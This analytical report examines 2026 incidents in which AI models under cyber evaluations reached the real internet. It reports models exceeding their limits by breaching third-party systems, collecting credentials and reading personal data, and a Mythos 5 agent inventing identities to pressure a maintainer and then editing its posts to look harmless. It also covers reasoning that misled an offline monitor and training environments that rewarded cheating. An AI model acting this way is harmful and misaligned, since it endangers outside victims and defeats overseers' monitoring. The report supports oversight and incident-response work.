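In one test, a model accidentally made its own target unreachable, which made the task impossible. It tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software running the test. The model tried to give up seven more times. It eventually found a third party's machine, gained administrator access, collected credentials and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget. Nobody was watching the run, but an automatic alert for a failed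 abort command would probably have prompted someone to check it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to test the search well. If each incident had the same independent chance of being found, finding all four would be consistent with a detection rate as low as 40 per cent (the lower end of an exact 95 per cent interval). The people who designed the search also already knew about the four incidents, and the phrase "similar or worse severity" does not rule out less serious ones. Anthropic separately checked recent internal tests and found that models had made use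 of several badly configured sandboxes but had not compromised anything outside them.

### Reasoning that misleads the auditor

An AI model does most of the reading in a large audit, and the model under investigation can mislead it. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, which read transcripts after a run, on the three July cases. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor too. When staff removed the model's reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

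The research prototype produced the opposite result. The monitor caught that case only because the model's written reasoning identified the harm, and would have missed it from the actions alone. Auditors should therefore search the records twice, once with the reasoning and once without it. This takes more computing power, but a lab can tolerate a slower search of old records than of a run in progress.

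Anthropic's own staff had also put too much trust in Claude's written reasoning. In July the company wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment. In September it conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on that reasoning.

It changed its view after experiments in which staff restarted a model partway through the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company in about 69 per cent of unedited reruns and 67 per cent of those with added proof that the business was genuine. A notice saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent,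 and most of the remaining engagement was only reading.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It was still right to publish the July report quickly, since victims needed the facts, but it would have been better to leave the question of the models' motives for later.

### Irregular's other customers

Anthropic was one of four labs with the same problem. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (7 August 2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. The legal technology site ComplexDiscovery noted that the OpenAI case was separate from the Hugging Face breach.

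Google's case took longer to become public. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. One company had the same name as a fictional target, and Gemini guessed a password to get in. It entered the other two using company credentials that it found in public repositories through web searches. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it.

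ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it hadn't needed to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had stopped in all three instances. But by then it had already entered three companies' systems, and the control that should have kept it off the internet had failed. Because Google didn't announce the incident, the public thought for six weeks that the fault had affected three labs.

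Irregular says it told the developers about the breaches in late July. Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review, and that it notified Irregular on 27 July. If both accounts are right, Anthropic's audit probably led to the discovery of the Google and Meta cases, which had been in the records since the tests.

### Who should have checked the connection

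Irregular ran the environment, so it should have known whether the machines could reach the internet. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that preventing that access is a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular said there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". This is true, but it makes the oversight look worse, because the models could reach the internet without getting past any safeguards.

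The labs were at least as responsible. They supplied unreleased models with the usual safeguards off, and they knew better than any contractor what those models could do. Anthropic also told Claude, without checking, that it had no internet access. A few attempts to load a public web page from inside the environment would have exposed the mistake. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have caught it by checking the connections beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly, and said it would handle the repairs as if the responsibility were its own.

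Evidence of the connection had been accumulating since January in transcripts where models described reaching real systems. These transcripts could have served as a warning, but nobody read them. According to Anthropic, nobody knew of the connection before July, so nobody could have warned about it.

Anthropic had some earlier signs of trouble with Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

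This was a weak signal, and a reasonable person could have made the same choice. Anthropic has less excuse for the flaws in some of its training environments, which let models earn rewards by cheating. Automated monitors had flagged these environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms. The company suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents but hasn't found a definite root cause.

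Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sandbox that has no internet access by default, and to verify this before each evaluation. The model should first try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision. Testers must confirm that each task has a solution, state which targets are in scope, and run a live monitor that ends the exercise if the model leaves that scope. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular went further and cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

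The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argued that the cases amount to a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. That is a good explanation of how the models got onto the internet, but not of what they did there. In Anthropic's later simulation of a misconfigured task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 12 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates are probably inflated, since the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, a badly configured sandbox seems much more dangerous with some models than with others.

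### Medicare and the US government sites

One of OpenAI's cases involved access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. This was nine days before OpenAI's on-call staff decided to let the ExploitGym run continue. OpenAI knew about the access in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. At a hearing on 6 October, OpenAI called this "not good enough".

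OpenAI waited between 10 and 40 days to pass the information on, depending on when in August it learned of the access. Investigators need some time to be sure which system an agent reached, but the system's owner can check its own logs and may have to change credentials or protect people's data. A short provisional warning is therefore more useful than a complete account a month later. Anthropic notified its first victims three days after identifying the incidents.

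On 25 September, OpenAI and Transluce separately revealed that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. The email-copying case followed in November.

Comparing a lab's internal search with an outside one like Transluce's gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both have missed. If one search finds *a* incidents, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

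*N* ≈ *ab*/*m*

Suppose a lab's search finds 40 incidents, an outside search finds 10, and 8 appear in both. The lab found 80% of the outsiders' cases, which suggests that its 40 incidents are about 80% of a total of 50. The two searches found 42 between them, so about 8 remain. The estimate will be too low if conspicuous incidents are easier for both searches to find, as they usually are. The public would still learn more from it than from a lab's assurance that it has looked carefully, and the lab would only have to say which of the outsiders' cases it had already found.

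### AISI's live-internet runs

AISI caught its own incident while the tests were still running. The tests consisted of 122 runs on two cyber ranges with seven models, which had internet access and ran without the developers' cyber classifiers. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert and then reviewed all 122 with automated scans and expert reading, as described in AISI's *Incident Report*.

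They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people. One agent left public messages with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

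AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI is also unsure how far the model understood that the people were real, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by Willison.

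The 10 runs with unsanctioned actions were 8 per cent of the total, but the rate varied widely between models. Nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 per cent), and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs.

Anthropic's July search, by comparison, found 6 bad runs among 141,006, or about 0.004 per cent. The two figures measure different things, so AISI's rate being some 1,900 times as high doesn't mean its tests were that much more dangerous. AISI gave every agent an internet connection, while Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude could have had one. Those runs also differed in model, task and date. For these reasons, the technology site BTW Media warned against turning the total into a failure rate. If only 1,000 of the runs (an invented number) had combined an open connection with a target the model couldn't reach,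 the rate would be 0.6 per cent.

The labs also counted different events. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's figure might well be zero. AISI's runs weren't independent of one another, since some agents reused what others had left behind. According to the threat-intelligence firm Red Sky Alliance, AISI describes its figure as a count, not a rate.

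### How long everyone took

All the dates below are from 2026. The entries marked "unclear" include some of the most important ones for victims.

| Case | Happened | Detected | Victim told | Made public | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic's audit |
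| Google, three companies | May | By late July | Unclear | 18 September | Apparently Irregular |
| Meta and OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Unclear | By late July | Unclear | By 7 August | Apparently Irregular |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 18 June | By August | 10 September | By 6 October | Probably OpenAI |
| OpenAI, US government sites | Summer | By 25 September | Unclear | 25 September | OpenAI and, separately, Transluce |
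| AISI, live-internet runs | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August | AISI's security monitoring |

Most of the delay came before anyone noticed the incidents. Anthropic's January case went undetected for about seven months and Google's for at least two. AISI noticed its incident within three days, through a general security alert that wasn't designed to monitor agents. It was also lucky, because the alert went off only after an agent used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. An agent using an ordinary connection might have gone undetected for longer.

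Relying on victims to detect intrusions is a poor substitute for monitoring by the labs. Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, but it runs a large technical platform and has its own security staff. The two organisations that Anthropic first contacted had not noticed the intrusions. Until a lab tells such a victim, the victim may keep using credentials that an agent has copied.

Once a lab knows about an incident, any further delay in disclosing it is largely the lab's own decision. Anthropic disclosed three incidents six days after identifying them. Google confirmed the breaches about seven weeks after Irregular notified it, and only after a newspaper had reported them.

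A lab can find old incidents only if it kept its transcripts and searches them, so the labs that look most careless in the table may simply have searched most thoroughly. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. For example, if a tester had a 50 per cent chance of an unnoticed incident and its scan would catch 80 per cent of incidents, finding nothing would reduce that chance to about 17 per cent. AISI has said it is also auditing its past evaluations, which matters because it had allowed internet access in earlier cyber tests too.
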